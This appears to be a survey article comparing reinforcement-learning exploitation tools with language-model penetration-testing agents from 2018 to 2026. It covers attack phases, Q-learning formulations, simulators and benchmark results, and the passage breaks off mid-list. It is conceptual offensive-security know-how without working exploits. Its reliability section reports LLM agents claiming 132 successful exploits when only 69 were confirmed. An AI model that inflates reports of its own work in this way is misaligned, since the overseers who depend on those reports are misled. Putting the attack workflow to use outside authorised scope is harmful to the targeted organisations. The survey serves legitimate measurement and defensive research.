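# The cyber-offence capability of language-model agents compared with earlier machine-learning exploitation tools, 2018 to 2026

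## Penetration testing and the two kinds of learning tool

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, meant to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Organisations hire specialists for this slow work. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that a test takes a great deal of labour and expertise and can damage the systems under attack. Researchers have therefore long tried to automate parts of the work, and since about 2018 some of their software has learned how to attack instead of following a script. DeepExploit, an early example, learned which ready-made attack to try against which machine. Newer tools give a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, a command line to work with. Criminals can use the same tools, so measuring what the tools can do also helps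 measure the threat they pose.

### One test, from permission to report

Suppose a furniture shop with thirty employees has a website, a file server in the back office and a database of customer orders, and the owner hires a penetration tester.

Before any technical work begins, the shop and the tester agree in writing on what the tester may touch and how far the attack may go. Testers call this agreement the rules of engagement. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a short companion to the NIST guide, describes it as the guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test. If the shop's rules cover the website and the office network but exclude the outside firm that handles card payments, a tester who ends up on that firm's machines has broken the agreement.

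The attack starts with reconnaissance. The tester works from outside, knowing little more than the shop's web address, and finds out which machines respond, which programs on them accept connections, and which versions of those programs are running. Suppose the website depends on a publishing program that is two years out of date.

Next the tester looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Public databases list known flaws, most of them under a reference number called a CVE, and the tester compares the shop's program versions with those lists. Set-up flaws include insecure default settings that nobody changed, which are usually easy to exploit, according to NIST.

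At this point the tester only suspects a vulnerability. To confirm it, the tester tries an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that makes use of a vulnerability. In the shop's case, the exploit works and gives the tester a command line on the web server, but under an account with few rights. Many exploits give only limited access like this, and the tester then needs another weakness to gain an administrator's rights. Testers call this step privilege escalation.

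The tester then moves on to other machines. The web server holds a stored password that an administrator has also used on the file server, and from the file server the tester can reach the order database. Each new machine reveals parts of the network that were invisible from outside, so the tester returns to reconnaissance. NIST divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with a loop from attack back to discovery. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the same process further, with separate phases for privilege escalation and lateral movement (the step from one machine to the next). Much of the difficulty lies in the loop between attack and discovery. An old publishing program and a reused password might each look minor on a list of defects, but together they expose every order the shop has taken.

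The tester finishes with a report on what is wrong, how serious it is and how to fix it. The shop's staff will waste days chasing any false entries.

Researchers can't measure a tool by letting it attack real shops, so they use stand-ins. A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle that is solved by exploiting a weakness to find a hidden string, the flag, and submitting it. Scoring is easy and automatic. But a CTF, as He and colleagues point out, typically presents one target that has already been identified, with no active defences. This leaves out most of the reconnaissance and all of the movement between machines. The usual scoring also gives zero both to an attempt that fails at the last step and to one that never got started. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a person or program can attempt a whole multi-step attack. A small one might contain working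 copies of the shop's web server, file server and database.

### What software did before it learned anything

Radack notes that by 2008 testers generally used automated tools for the early work of finding systems, services and possible weaknesses. A port scanner lists the machines that respond and the services on them. A vulnerability scanner also checks what it finds against a database of known flaws.

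These scanners run almost unattended, but NIST gives several reasons why their output needs an expert to interpret it. Scanners often report vulnerabilities that do not exist. They recognise only flaws whose signatures are in their database, so an out-of-date database misses new flaws. They also rate each weakness in isolation, which makes them poor at spotting how an attacker could chain several together. A scanner would probably flag the shop's old publishing program, but it would not show that the program leads to the order database.

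Metasploit, a widely used framework that dates from 2003, automates parts of exploitation. It has ready-made exploits, along with modules for scanning and for work on a machine after the break-in. The user chooses an exploit, a target and what to run there if the exploit succeeds, then launches it. Metasploit can also import a scanner's findings and match them to exploits. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,253 valid Metasploit modules for its tool's reference database.

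A tester in the 2010s could get a list of suspected vulnerabilities from one program and working exploits for many of them from another. The tester still had to decide which module to run against which machine, in what order, and what to do when it failed. Learning tools are meant to automate these decisions.

### A fixed list and a blank command line

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by reward and penalty to choose actions that lead to a goal. The designer decides what the program can observe, which actions it may take and what earns a reward. Through many practice attacks the program then forms a policy, a rule that says what action to take in each state. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, worked with a simulated company network small enough to count. The attacker has to find a piece of data and move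 it to a machine outside. It has five types of action: scan a network, look for services on a machine, exploit a service, look for data, and send data out. With 11 machines, 4 networks, 13 services and 5 data items, every possible combination of an action with its targets comes to

(11 × 4) + (2 × 11²) + (11 × 13) + (11² × 5) = 1,034 actions.

The terms count, in order, the network scans, the searches for services and for data, the exploits, and the data transfers. In the basic scoring, a successful attack earns 100 points, each step deducts 1 and a failed action deducts 10, so shorter routes score higher. The network can be in roughly 7.8 × 10¹⁷ states, far too many for anyone to write the policy by hand. Each choice is still simple because the program picks from a list of actions that are valid at that moment. The list includes single moves such as "exploit this service on that machine",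 but not writing an exploit.

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs commands through software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting that may repeat many times. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the work loop. An LLM agent has a policy too, which in most such agents takes the form of prompts, or written instructions to the model (*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, 2026). Nobody has to list the possible actions in advance. On the shop's web server, an agent with a command line could open a settings file, notice a line that looks like a password, and try it on the file server, even if no designer had thought of that move.

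This freedom also leads to errors. Li and colleagues found that language models often gave Metasploit plausible names for modules that did not exist, and they had to add a component that replaces an invented name with the closest real one. An RL tool cannot make this mistake because it never writes a command, but experts have to build its practice environment and tune its rewards. A tool that runs without help in a simulator may also be hard to use anywhere else.

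### Why "RL versus LLM" is a loose contrast

Reinforcement learning is a way of training, and a large language model is a kind of model. One system can easily be both. In *Pentest-R1* (2025), researchers trained a language model for penetration testing with two rounds of RL, first on records of how experts had solved exercises and then in a live environment where the model's own commands worked or failed. The team behind *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a language model to take full control, known as root, of a Linux machine on which it already had a limited account. Their main reward for an attempt *e* was

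R(e) = 2 · 1{root(e)} − 1,

where the term 1{root(e)} equals 1 if a check confirms that the model got root and 0 if not. Success therefore scores +1 and failure −1, which is the same kind of signal that the older RL tools learned from. This is no fringe practice. He and colleagues, who reviewed 81 papers, treat language models trained on such checkable rewards as the latest stage in the design of these agents.

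Some LLM agents also blur the distinction because they work from predefined actions. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), researchers gave an LLM agent a set of attack actions, including Metasploit modules, and left it to fill in only details such as the target's address. They chose this design partly because language models make errors when they write long commands. Ondřej and colleagues also ran a language model in their simulated network, where it had to choose from the same five types of action as the RL agents.

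The consistent difference between these systems is what they can do at each step. Some pick from a list of actions that a person wrote beforehand, and others compose their own commands. Nie and colleagues make the related observation that the breadth of an agent's possible actions largely determines which security tasks it can take on. Here, an "RL tool" is a system that learned by reward to choose from a fixed list, and an "LLM agent" is one that writes its own commands, however it was trained. Without this distinction, readers could mistake an RL-trained language model's win over a tool from 2018 for evidence against reinforcement learning.

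### Four questions

"How good is AI at hacking?" runs several questions together, and they can have different answers for the same tool.

Generality is the variety of targets and weaknesses a tool can handle before someone has to retrain or reprogram it. A tool that breaks into a furniture shop's computers through a well-known software flaw may be useless against a bank that wrote its own software.

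Autonomy is how much of an attack a system decides on and carries out without a person. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) recounts that early LLM tools suggested next steps to a human operator; with PentestGPT, for example, a person typed every command and pasted the result back. Later agents carry out reconnaissance, exploitation and the work after the break-in themselves.

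Reliability covers how consistently a system succeeds on repeated tries, whether the findings it reports are true, and whether it stays within its authorised scope. Reported findings deserve more suspicion than they usually get. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLM-based systems on 20 tasks, each with a named, publicly known vulnerability to exploit. Each system had three tries per task with each of two language models, for a total of 360 runs, and the researchers checked the full record of every run by hand. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but the check confirmed only 69, so the reported success rate was 37% and the actual rate was 19%. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates are dated, but reported successes still need an independent check.

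Uplift is how much AI improves a person's results compared with doing the same work without it. A tool's score when working alone cannot measure uplift, because software that completes half an attack may save an expert five minutes but help a beginner continue past the point where they would have given up. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people working with the tool to similar people working without it.

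An experiment by Ondřej and colleagues on a simulated network shows how much an agent's autonomy and generality can differ. They trained agents on five versions of the network that differed only in the numerical addresses of the machines and subnetworks, then tested them on a sixth version with new addresses. RL agents whose choices depended on particular addresses did well on the networks they had trained on but very badly on the new one. Such an agent scores as high as possible for autonomy, since no person takes part in the attack, but close to nothing for generality, since it stops working when machines are renumbered, as companies routinely do.

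The prompted language model had the highest success rate on the sixth network, though it needed more computing power and sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. It more likely led because it already had general knowledge of networks and had never tied its choices to the addresses on the other five. Free-form commands cannot explain the lead, because the model could not issue them. An RL agent that remembered machines by their role, such as "a host with this service open", also coped with the change better than the agents that relied on addresses, so at least some of those agents' brittleness came from how the designers had described the network to them.

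## Reinforcement-learning tools from 2018 onward

Reinforcement-learning (RL) tools learn to attack through reward and penalty, which requires a mathematical description of the attack. Designers usually describe it as a Markov decision process, a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of RL tools follow from how their designers defined this process.

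### A break-in as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has four parts. A state is the situation at one moment, an action is something the program may do in that situation, and a reward is the score it gets for the action. The fourth part, the transition function, gives the probability of each possible next state:

T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the state that follows.

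The furniture shop in the earlier example has a web server, a file server and an order database. For each machine, a simple state could record whether the attacker has found it, can reach it and controls it. The designer might award 100 points for control of the database and deduct 1 for every action. If an exploit against the web server works 80% of the time, the transition function assigns probability 0.8 to the attacker controlling that server and 0.2 to the state staying the same.

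The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the attacker got there. Anything that matters later must therefore be part of the state. If the state doesn't record that an exploit has already failed twice, the program cannot take those failures into account.

But every added fact makes the problem larger. With three yes/no facts, each machine has 2³ = 8 possible states, so three machines have 8³ = 512 joint states and ten have 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Some of these can never occur, since an attacker cannot control a machine they have not found, but each new machine still multiplies the total by eight. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2019) used a more detailed state, which also recorded whether the attacker knew each service on each machine to be present, knew it to be absent, or did not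 know. With 16 machines and five services, that knowledge alone can take 3⁸⁰ forms, roughly 10³⁸.

The program's goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole attack. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the policy maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 35 today, so the program prefers a short attack to a long one.

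### How Q-learning finds a policy

If the designer knew every transition probability, a computer could in principle work out the best policy without practice. In penetration testing, those probabilities are hard to get because they differ between systems and change whenever somebody releases new software or a new exploit. Schwartz therefore chose RL, in which the program learns by trying actions and observing the results, without needing the transition probabilities.

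Q-learning, the method Schwartz used, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much total reward will follow if the program takes action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action a′ in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

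Suppose the program has never tried a certain exploit on the shop's web server, so its estimate is 0. It tries the exploit, pays 1 point for the action, and lands in a state whose best next action it already values at 100. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, the new estimate is

0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 100 − 0) = 44.5.

If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate rises to 66.75, then to about 77.9, and approaches 89. Actions that lead to the exploit also gain value. Suppose a scan makes this exploit available while the exploit's value is still 44.5. The first update for the scan gives 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 44.5), or about 19.5. The scan earned nothing by itself, but it now has a high estimated value because it leads to the exploit. A long attack must be repeated many times before the final reward affects the estimated value of its first steps.

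The program must also try actions that look bad, or it will repeat the first route that worked. A common rule is to choose an action at random with some probability and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. Two of the three programs that Schwartz tested started by choosing every action at random and gradually reduced the random share to 5%.

The simplest way to store the estimates is in a table with one entry for every state and action. A table is fast, but what the program learns about one state does not help it in a nearly identical one. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate for every action. This takes longer to compute, but the program can apply what it learns about one state to similar states.

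### An attacker who cannot see everything

A real attacker rarely knows the true state. Before a scan, the file server might run any of several operating systems, only some of which have the flaw the attacker can use. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this uncertainty. The attacker can't see the state directly, but receives an observation after each action and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

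*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) represented an attacker's uncertainty about a target as probabilities and updated them after each action, five years before the first learning tools. In one example, a single Windows machine has eight possible configurations, each with probability 1/8. A scan checks one port, a numbered entry point for network connections. If the port is open, six configurations remain, each with probability 1/6. If it is closed, two remain, each with probability 1/2. An exploit tried without the scan also gives information if it fails, because it rules out the one configuration on which it would have worked and leaves the other seven at 1/7 each.

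This lets a program decide when a scan is worth running. Scans take time and create network traffic that a defender may notice, yet older automated tools ran all their scans before launching any exploits. In another example from Sarraute and colleagues, the attacker has four exploits, and the target's most likely operating system is Windows. The computed policy first checks port 80, the usual port for websites, because the two most promising exploits both use it. If the port is open, the attacker launches the Windows exploit without checking the operating system, because the check's expected benefit is too small to justify the added time and traffic. If that exploit fails, the attacker tries the Linux exploit for the same port and then the others.

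The programs in this study calculated a policy from a full model instead of learning one. The model included the chance that each piece of software had changed since the last test, which the researchers estimated by hand. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had a map of the network and lacked only the configuration of each machine. That assumption suits a company that regularly tests its own network, where users install software without telling anyone but the network's layout seldom changes. An outsider would lack the map too. A POMDP could treat the map as hidden, but it would need many more states.

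The calculation was already too large for most networks. Running time grew exponentially with the number of machines, and at eight machines the solver ran out of memory while reading the problem. With one attacking machine, one target and only ten or twenty days since the last test, the method could handle 50 exploits. Sarraute and colleagues therefore suggested solving each pair of connected machines separately and using a second planner to combine the results.

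Schwartz avoided much of this difficulty by including "unknown" in the state as an ordinary value. This makes the state fully observable, so the program can use plain Q-learning. But it cannot record that an unscanned machine is probably running Windows.

### DeepExploit

The Japanese security researcher Isao Takaesu showed DeepExploit at the Black Hat conference in 2018. It applied RL to working software instead of a mathematical model. The tool controls Metasploit, and the project description, *Deep Exploit*, sets out four steps.

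DeepExploit first collects information about the target. A port scanner reports the operating system, the open ports, and the name and version of the program behind each port. If the target runs a website, DeepExploit also crawls the pages for signs of particular products. It detects some signs by matching fixed text patterns and others with a simple statistical classifier trained to recognise, for example, cookies set by the publishing program Joomla.

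DeepExploit next chooses a payload, which in Metasploit is the code that runs on the target after a successful exploit, for example to open a command line for the attacker. Its neural network selects one of 593 payloads based on information about the target. *GAIL-PT* (2022), a study that used DeepExploit for comparison, lists five inputs: the operating system, the service, the product version, the protocol and the type of exploit module.

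If the attack succeeds, DeepExploit uses the captured server in the third step as a relay to reach internal machines that it could not contact directly, and repeats the first two steps on them. Finally, it writes a report on the vulnerabilities it found.

DeepExploit learns using A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The actor gives each possible action a probability, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. When an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, the actor gives it a higher probability in future. "Asynchronous" means that many copies of the program train at the same time and send their corrections to a shared network, which shortens training. During training, DeepExploit launched more than 10,000 exploits at servers such as Metasploitable2, a Linux system deliberately built with known flaws.

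The tool also had a "brute force mode" that used no learning, according to *Deep Exploit* (Fi8sVrs, 2018), a forum post that reproduces an early version of the project description. The user typed in product names, and the tool tried every matching combination of exploit module, target type and payload. The Metasploit version in that post had 1,699 exploits and 503 payloads. Brute force is a natural baseline for the learned mode, since comparing the two would show how many attempts learning saves and how many successful attacks it misses.

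According to its project description, Takaesu's Deep Exploit can exploit a target in a "minimum 1 attempt". This is a best case and could be true of a tool that usually needs fifty attempts. The abstract of a later conference talk, *Deep Exploit* (Takaesu, 2019), makes the same claim. Neither source gives a success rate, an average number of attempts or a comparison with brute force, and the only public evidence from Takaesu is demonstrations. The project description still called the tool a beta. It also described the tool as "fully automated", although a person had to choose the target and set up the training.

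The most detailed outside test of DeepExploit came in *GAIL-PT* (2022), which ran it on Metasploitable2 for 200,000 practice attacks of up to 30 steps each. A successful exploit earned 100 points if it also gained full control of the machine and 1 point if it did not, while a failure lost 1 point. Late in training, the measure of the network's error often rose sharply, and the model failed to converge. The researchers had to change the error formula before they could use DeepExploit as a baseline.

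The researchers then added a second network that rewarded the program for imitating recorded successful attacks. The recordings came from already trained models, so no human expert had to supply them. With about 57,000 recorded examples, the improved version earned a total reward 243% higher than the repaired DeepExploit. The gain shows that the original program was far from the best policy even on the machine it trained on. The results don't indicate how either version would perform on other machines, because the researchers counted successes on that same machine. Metasploit's catalogue also limited what any person or program could achieve with it, because it had working attacks for only 11 types of service on that machine.

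### NASim: sixteen machines and two minutes of practice

Schwartz wrote *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* as an undergraduate thesis at the University of Queensland, supervised by Hanna Kurniawati. The simulator built for the thesis became known as the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), and other researchers have since extended it several times.

NASim represents a network as groups of machines with firewalls between them. The attacking program can scan a machine or launch exploits at it, each of which works against only one service. Once it controls a machine, it can reach others in the same group and in neighbouring groups, unless a firewall blocks the service it is targeting. The reward is the value of any newly captured machine minus a penalty for the action.

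Schwartz compared three learners on three layouts. Every layout had 16 machines, five exploitable services and two sensitive machines worth 10 points each. Each action cost 1 point. The learners knew the layout of the network but not which services each machine ran. One learner stored its estimates in a table and explored at random. Another also used a table but favoured actions it had rarely tried, and the last used deep Q-learning. Each practised for two minutes on one core of a laptop and then made 30 test attacks of up to 500 steps. Schwartz also tested a program that chose every action at random. These are the shares of test attacks that captured both sensitive machines:

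| Network layout | Random actions | Table, random exploration | Table, favouring rare actions | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Single site | 97% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Multiple sites | 53% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The random column is the baseline for the others. On the single-site network, a program choosing actions at random succeeded 97% of the time, because it had 500 steps and only a short list of actions. A high success rate there is therefore no evidence of skill. The learners were much more efficient, though. They reached scores of 16 or 17 on that network, while the random program's best was −49.

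The two sensitive machines are worth 20 points together, and capturing them takes at least three exploits, so 17 is the highest possible score and leaves no points for a scan. A program that scored 17 went straight to the right exploit on each of three machines without checking what they were running. It could do this because it had already attacked the same unchanged network thousands of times. Schwartz concluded that RL works on different network layouts. This is true of the learning method, which needed no redesign between layouts, but each trained policy was tested only on the network where it had practised. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the policies generalise.

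Network size was the other limit. Schwartz generated networks of 3 to 43 machines and trained for two minutes on each. Deep Q-learning and the table that favoured rarely tried actions got rapidly worse beyond 18 machines. The other table held up to 33 machines but did worse than random choice at 43. When Schwartz instead raised the number of exploits on an 18-machine network from 1 to 51, both tables still performed well, but deep Q-learning did little better than random. More exploits required a larger neural network, which made each step slower, so the agent got less practice in the two minutes. More training time would probably have raised some of these limits, but the number of states would still have grown exponentially, and company networks often have hundreds of machines.

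*Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) extended NASim with vulnerability scanning, wiretapping and actions for use after a break-in, and introduced three scenarios that each required different moves. Q-learning had performed well in Schwartz's work, but here it completed only the first stage of one scenario.

### CyberBattleSim and AutoPentest-DRL

Microsoft released a simulator, CyberBattleSim, in April 2021. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) presents it as an experimental research project for studying how automated agents behave in a simulated company network, with the aim of improving defence. The simulator focuses on how an attacker moves from machine to machine. The network has no fixed size. VentureBeat's *Microsoft open sources tool to use AI in simulated attacks* explains that the researcher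 creates the machines and specifies their services, vulnerabilities and security controls, and that simulated attackers then try actions at random. CyberBattleSim is a tool for running experiments, like NASim, and its results depend heavily on the network the researcher builds.

The Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology developed AutoPentest-DRL mainly for teaching. *Automated Penetration Testing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 workshop paper by Hu, Beuran and Tan, describes its method, which combines RL with older planning software. They used data on real servers from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to fill in a model of a small company network. A program called MulVAL then generated an attack tree, a diagram of every step that could lead to the goal and what each one requires. An ordinary search listed all the complete routes through the tree,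 and the researchers used deep Q-learning to pick the best one.

The reward for each vulnerability was its overall severity score multiplied by its ease-of-exploitation score and divided by 10, with both scores taken from public severity ratings. A flaw rated 10 on both was worth 10 points, and one rated 4.3 and 8.6 was worth about 3.7. Running code or opening a file on the way earned 1.5 points, and reaching the goal earned 100.

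The test network consisted of a web server, a file server and a workstation. Hu and colleagues kept this layout and varied the vulnerabilities to produce 2,000 attack trees for training and 1,000 for testing. The program found the best route in 86.3% of the test trees and a valid but inferior one in the rest. Learning appears to have added little here, because once a search has listed every route, a few lines of code can add up the scores and choose the best one every time. The best routes also took fewer than two steps on average after the search had simplified the tree, which left the program little to decide. Learning could be more useful on networks with too many routes to list, but Hu and colleagues did not test one.

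The program also worked from full knowledge of every vulnerability, and the part that would attack real machines was unfinished when the paper appeared. The first public release included a mode for attacking real networks, but it is "semi-automatic" and needs a person to do some preparation, according to sec.today's *AutoPentest-DRL v0.1 releases*. The same article reports that the "logical" mode only prints the best route.

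### From the simulator to a real network

DeepExploit trained by attacking real software on a few practice servers, while NASim and CyberBattleSim provided simulated networks for programs to train on.

Researchers use simulators because they are fast. NASim ran between about 17,000 and 126,000 actions per second on a laptop. When Schwartz tried the same kinds of action between two virtual machines, which are complete computers running as software, scanning one port took a quarter of a second and an exploit took three to five seconds. One of the table-based learners completed 240,999 practice attacks on the standard network in two minutes. A successful attack there needs at least three exploits, and an unsuccessful one uses all 500 steps, so at three seconds per exploit, the same practice on virtual machines would have taken at least 25 days.

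Simulators run fast because they leave out details of real networks. In NASim, scans always return correct results, exploits never crash their targets, and no administrator notices the attack and shuts the attacker out. Researchers call the resulting difference between a program's performance in the simulator and on real machines the sim-to-real gap.

NASim's treatment of failure shows how such a gap can arise. Schwartz gave exploits success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The state does not record failed attempts, so each new try has the same chance of success. An exploit with a probability of 0.5 will work at least once in five tries about 97% of the time, and a program trained in NASim learns to keep trying. Sarraute and colleagues had argued against this model, holding that an exploit either fits the target's configuration or does not, so a second attempt gives the same result as the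 first. If they are right, five tries succeed 50% of the time, the same as one, and the other four only give the defender more chances to notice. A policy that is nearly perfect under one assumption can therefore be wasteful and conspicuous under the other. Some real exploits do fail at random, so the truth probably lies between the two.

The example also qualifies the main argument for RL, which is that the learner needs no model of how exploits turn out. Whoever builds the learner's simulator still needs one, and Schwartz had to put in the success probabilities that earlier planners had also needed. A program that practises on real software, as DeepExploit did, avoids this problem but takes longer to train.

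*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulators and real networks into two parts. The paper is about programs that defend networks, but attackers trained in simulators face the same gap. The first part is virtualisation, meaning how closely the simulated machines, users and opponents resemble real ones. The second is how the designer has modelled the task, including what the program observes and which actions it can take. Virtual machines can do much to close the first part but don't help with the second, so a program might practise on perfect copies of the shop's servers and still fail because its state has no place for a stored password. The paper also warns that programs can score very well by learning quirks of the simulator, then behave unpredictably on a real network.

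Two kinds of remedy have followed. One is to make the practice environment more realistic. *NASimEmu* (2023) pairs the NASim simulator with an emulator that runs real software on virtual machines, so a program can practise quickly in the simulator and then move to something closer to a real network.

The other remedy is to vary the training networks. *NASimJax* (2026), a version of the simulator rewritten to run on graphics processors, draws a different network for each practice attack from a range that the researcher sets. A program that never sees the same network twice cannot memorise the right three exploits, as Schwartz's learners could, so it has to scan and learn what the results imply. *NASimJax* argues that policies trained on narrow scenarios fail on new ones, and that differences in network structure matter more than surface realism. The experiment by Ondřej and colleagues supports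 the first claim, since new addresses alone defeated some of their agents, even though the simulator was equally realistic in training and testing. Variety does not correct a flaw that all the networks share, however. If exploits fail at random in every network, the program will still learn to retry them.

Neither remedy shows whether the resulting program works on real machines, and researchers seldom check. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that most studies it found with such simulators tested their programs only in the simulator, often because the simulator was too abstract for anything else. The researchers trained their own defending agent in a simulator and then ran it on a cyber range, using an interface that translated events on the range into the simulator's terms and the agent's decisions into real commands. The test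 covered only the one network they had built on the range. An attacking program would need a similar interface, as well as working code for each action in its list.

By October 2026, transferring trained programs to new environments had become a research subject of its own. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) covers transfer both between simulators and from a simulator to a real system. Testing a program in a second simulator is an easy way to catch reliance on the first one's quirks, because a tactic that works only under one simulator's rules should fail under another's. A program that passes may still depend on simplifications that both simulators share, such as scans that are always accurate.

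## Language-model agents from PentestGPT onward

An RL tool such as DeepExploit has to learn from practice which attacks suit which machines. A large language model is trained on software manuals, source code and accounts of past break-ins, so it can suggest a plausible attack on a machine it has never practised on. In 2023 researchers began to test whether this knowledge was enough for a whole penetration test. The models of that time handled many single steps well but lost track of the overall attack, and much of the later design work has aimed to fix this.

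### Three chatbots and an expert at the keyboard

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PentestGPT*, began by measuring what the models could do without special software. They took 13 practice machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub: seven easy, four medium and two hard. They divided the standard solution for each machine into sub-tasks, such as scanning ports or exploiting a particular flaw, so that an incomplete attempt still earned some credit. Three certified testers then attacked the machines independently, and the researchers adjusted the sub-tasks to allow for other valid solutions, which gave a final list of 182 sub-tasks.

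The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and none could run commands. A certified tester typed in each suggestion and pasted the result back into the chat, under instructions to add nothing and to carry out even obvious mistakes. The tester still contributed some expertise, correcting commands that failed only because the model had learned an older version of a tool, and using their own knowledge to operate graphical programs.

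GPT-4 completed five machines, Bard two and GPT-3.5 one. None of them completed a hard machine. All three were good at routine work, and each completed nine of the 12 port-scanning sub-tasks.

Lost context was the most common cause of failure, occurring 74 times in 195 trials. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a single long scan could push earlier findings out of it. Wrong or invented commands came next, with 55 cases. The models also tended to pursue whatever the conversation had mentioned last. In the furniture shop, a model might find the stored password on the web server, turn to a promising form on the website, and never try the password on the file server.

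### PentestGPT's modules and task tree

Deng and colleagues based their remedy on human teams, in which a lead tester keeps track of the whole test and junior testers carry out individual tasks. PentestGPT has three modules, each with its own conversation with the language model.

The reasoning module keeps the overview in a task tree, which is an indented list of what the attacker has tried, what they found and what remains to do. For the shop, part of it might look like this:

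1. Scan the web server (done: website and remote login are open)
2. Test the services
   - Remote login: guess passwords (failed)
   - Website: identify the publishing program (done: two years out of date)
   - Website: look for a known exploit (to do)

After each result, the module updates the tree and checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, because the result of one command should not alter the whole plan. If anything else has changed, the model must redo the update. The module then picks the open task it rates most likely to lead to a break-in.

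The generation module turns that task into exact commands. It starts a new conversation for each task so that earlier output cannot interfere. The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and source code before passing them to the other modules.

The tree preserves the main findings after the conversation that produced them outgrows the context window. On the VulnHub machine Hackable II, GPT-4 without PentestGPT found that it could upload files through a file-transfer service, but it never connected this with the website, which displayed the same files. With PentestGPT, the model examined both services before committing to either, found the shared files and got a command line on the machine.

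A person still ran every command, and could also correct the tree by hand.

### The 228.6% gain

Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT on the same 13 machines with two different models.

| Set-up | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) | Machines solved (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 42 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 with PentestGPT | 50 | 2 |
| GPT-4 alone | 87 | 5 |
| GPT-4 with PentestGPT | 138 | 8 |

The eight solved machines were six easy ones and two medium ones.

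The paper's headline figure is a 228.6% increase in task completion over GPT-3.5, from 42 sub-tasks to 138. This compares GPT-4 with PentestGPT to GPT-3.5 without it, so the increase includes the difference between the two models. With the model held constant, PentestGPT's gain is 19% for GPT-3.5 and 58.6% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 95 completed sub-tasks for GPT-4 alone, which would reduce the gain to 45%.

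The PentestGPT website repeats the 228.6% gain but gives task completion rates of 35% for GPT-3.5 and 80% for PentestGPT. Eighty is 2.286 times 35, so the gain is 128.6%. These rates also differ from the paper's counts, which work out to 23% and 76%.

Removing PentestGPT's modules one at a time shows more clearly what each contributed. With GPT-4, the system completed 115 sub-tasks without the parsing module, 100 without generation and 74 without reasoning. GPT-4 completed 87 with no modules at all, so dividing up the work reduced performance when no module kept track of the overall test.

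The researchers also tried ten machines then active on HackTheBox, with five tries at each. They counted a machine as solved if any try succeeded. Their paper gives the number solved as four, five and six in different places, but the results for each machine show five, with 17 successes in 50 tries.

### From adviser to agent

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VulnBot*, tested PentestGPT without a human operator. Their program copied each command from PentestGPT's answer, ran it and pasted back the result. PentestGPT ran on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and attempted the 33 tasks in AutoPenBench, 11 of which involve real, publicly known flaws. It solved three tasks. Llama 3.1 405B without PentestGPT also solved three.

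This is weak evidence about the original system, which performed best with GPT-4. But *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* reports a similar result from a test in which people did little more than run commands and accept default options. PentestGPT could list a target's open services but did much worse after that step. The experts in the original study may have helped more than they were meant to.

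According to He and colleagues, the next generation of systems gave the model direct access to scanners, exploit frameworks and a command line. This removed the human go-between, but in long attacks the tools' output accumulated until the model's reasoning got worse. Many designers responded by dividing the work among several agents, each with a shorter context.

VulnBot, the system that Kong and colleagues built, has separate agents for reconnaissance, scanning for vulnerabilities, and exploitation. Each agent works through the same loop:

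1. A planner writes a list of tasks and notes which ones depend on others. "Try the password on the file server" cannot start until "read the settings file" has finished.
2. A generator turns the next task into a command.
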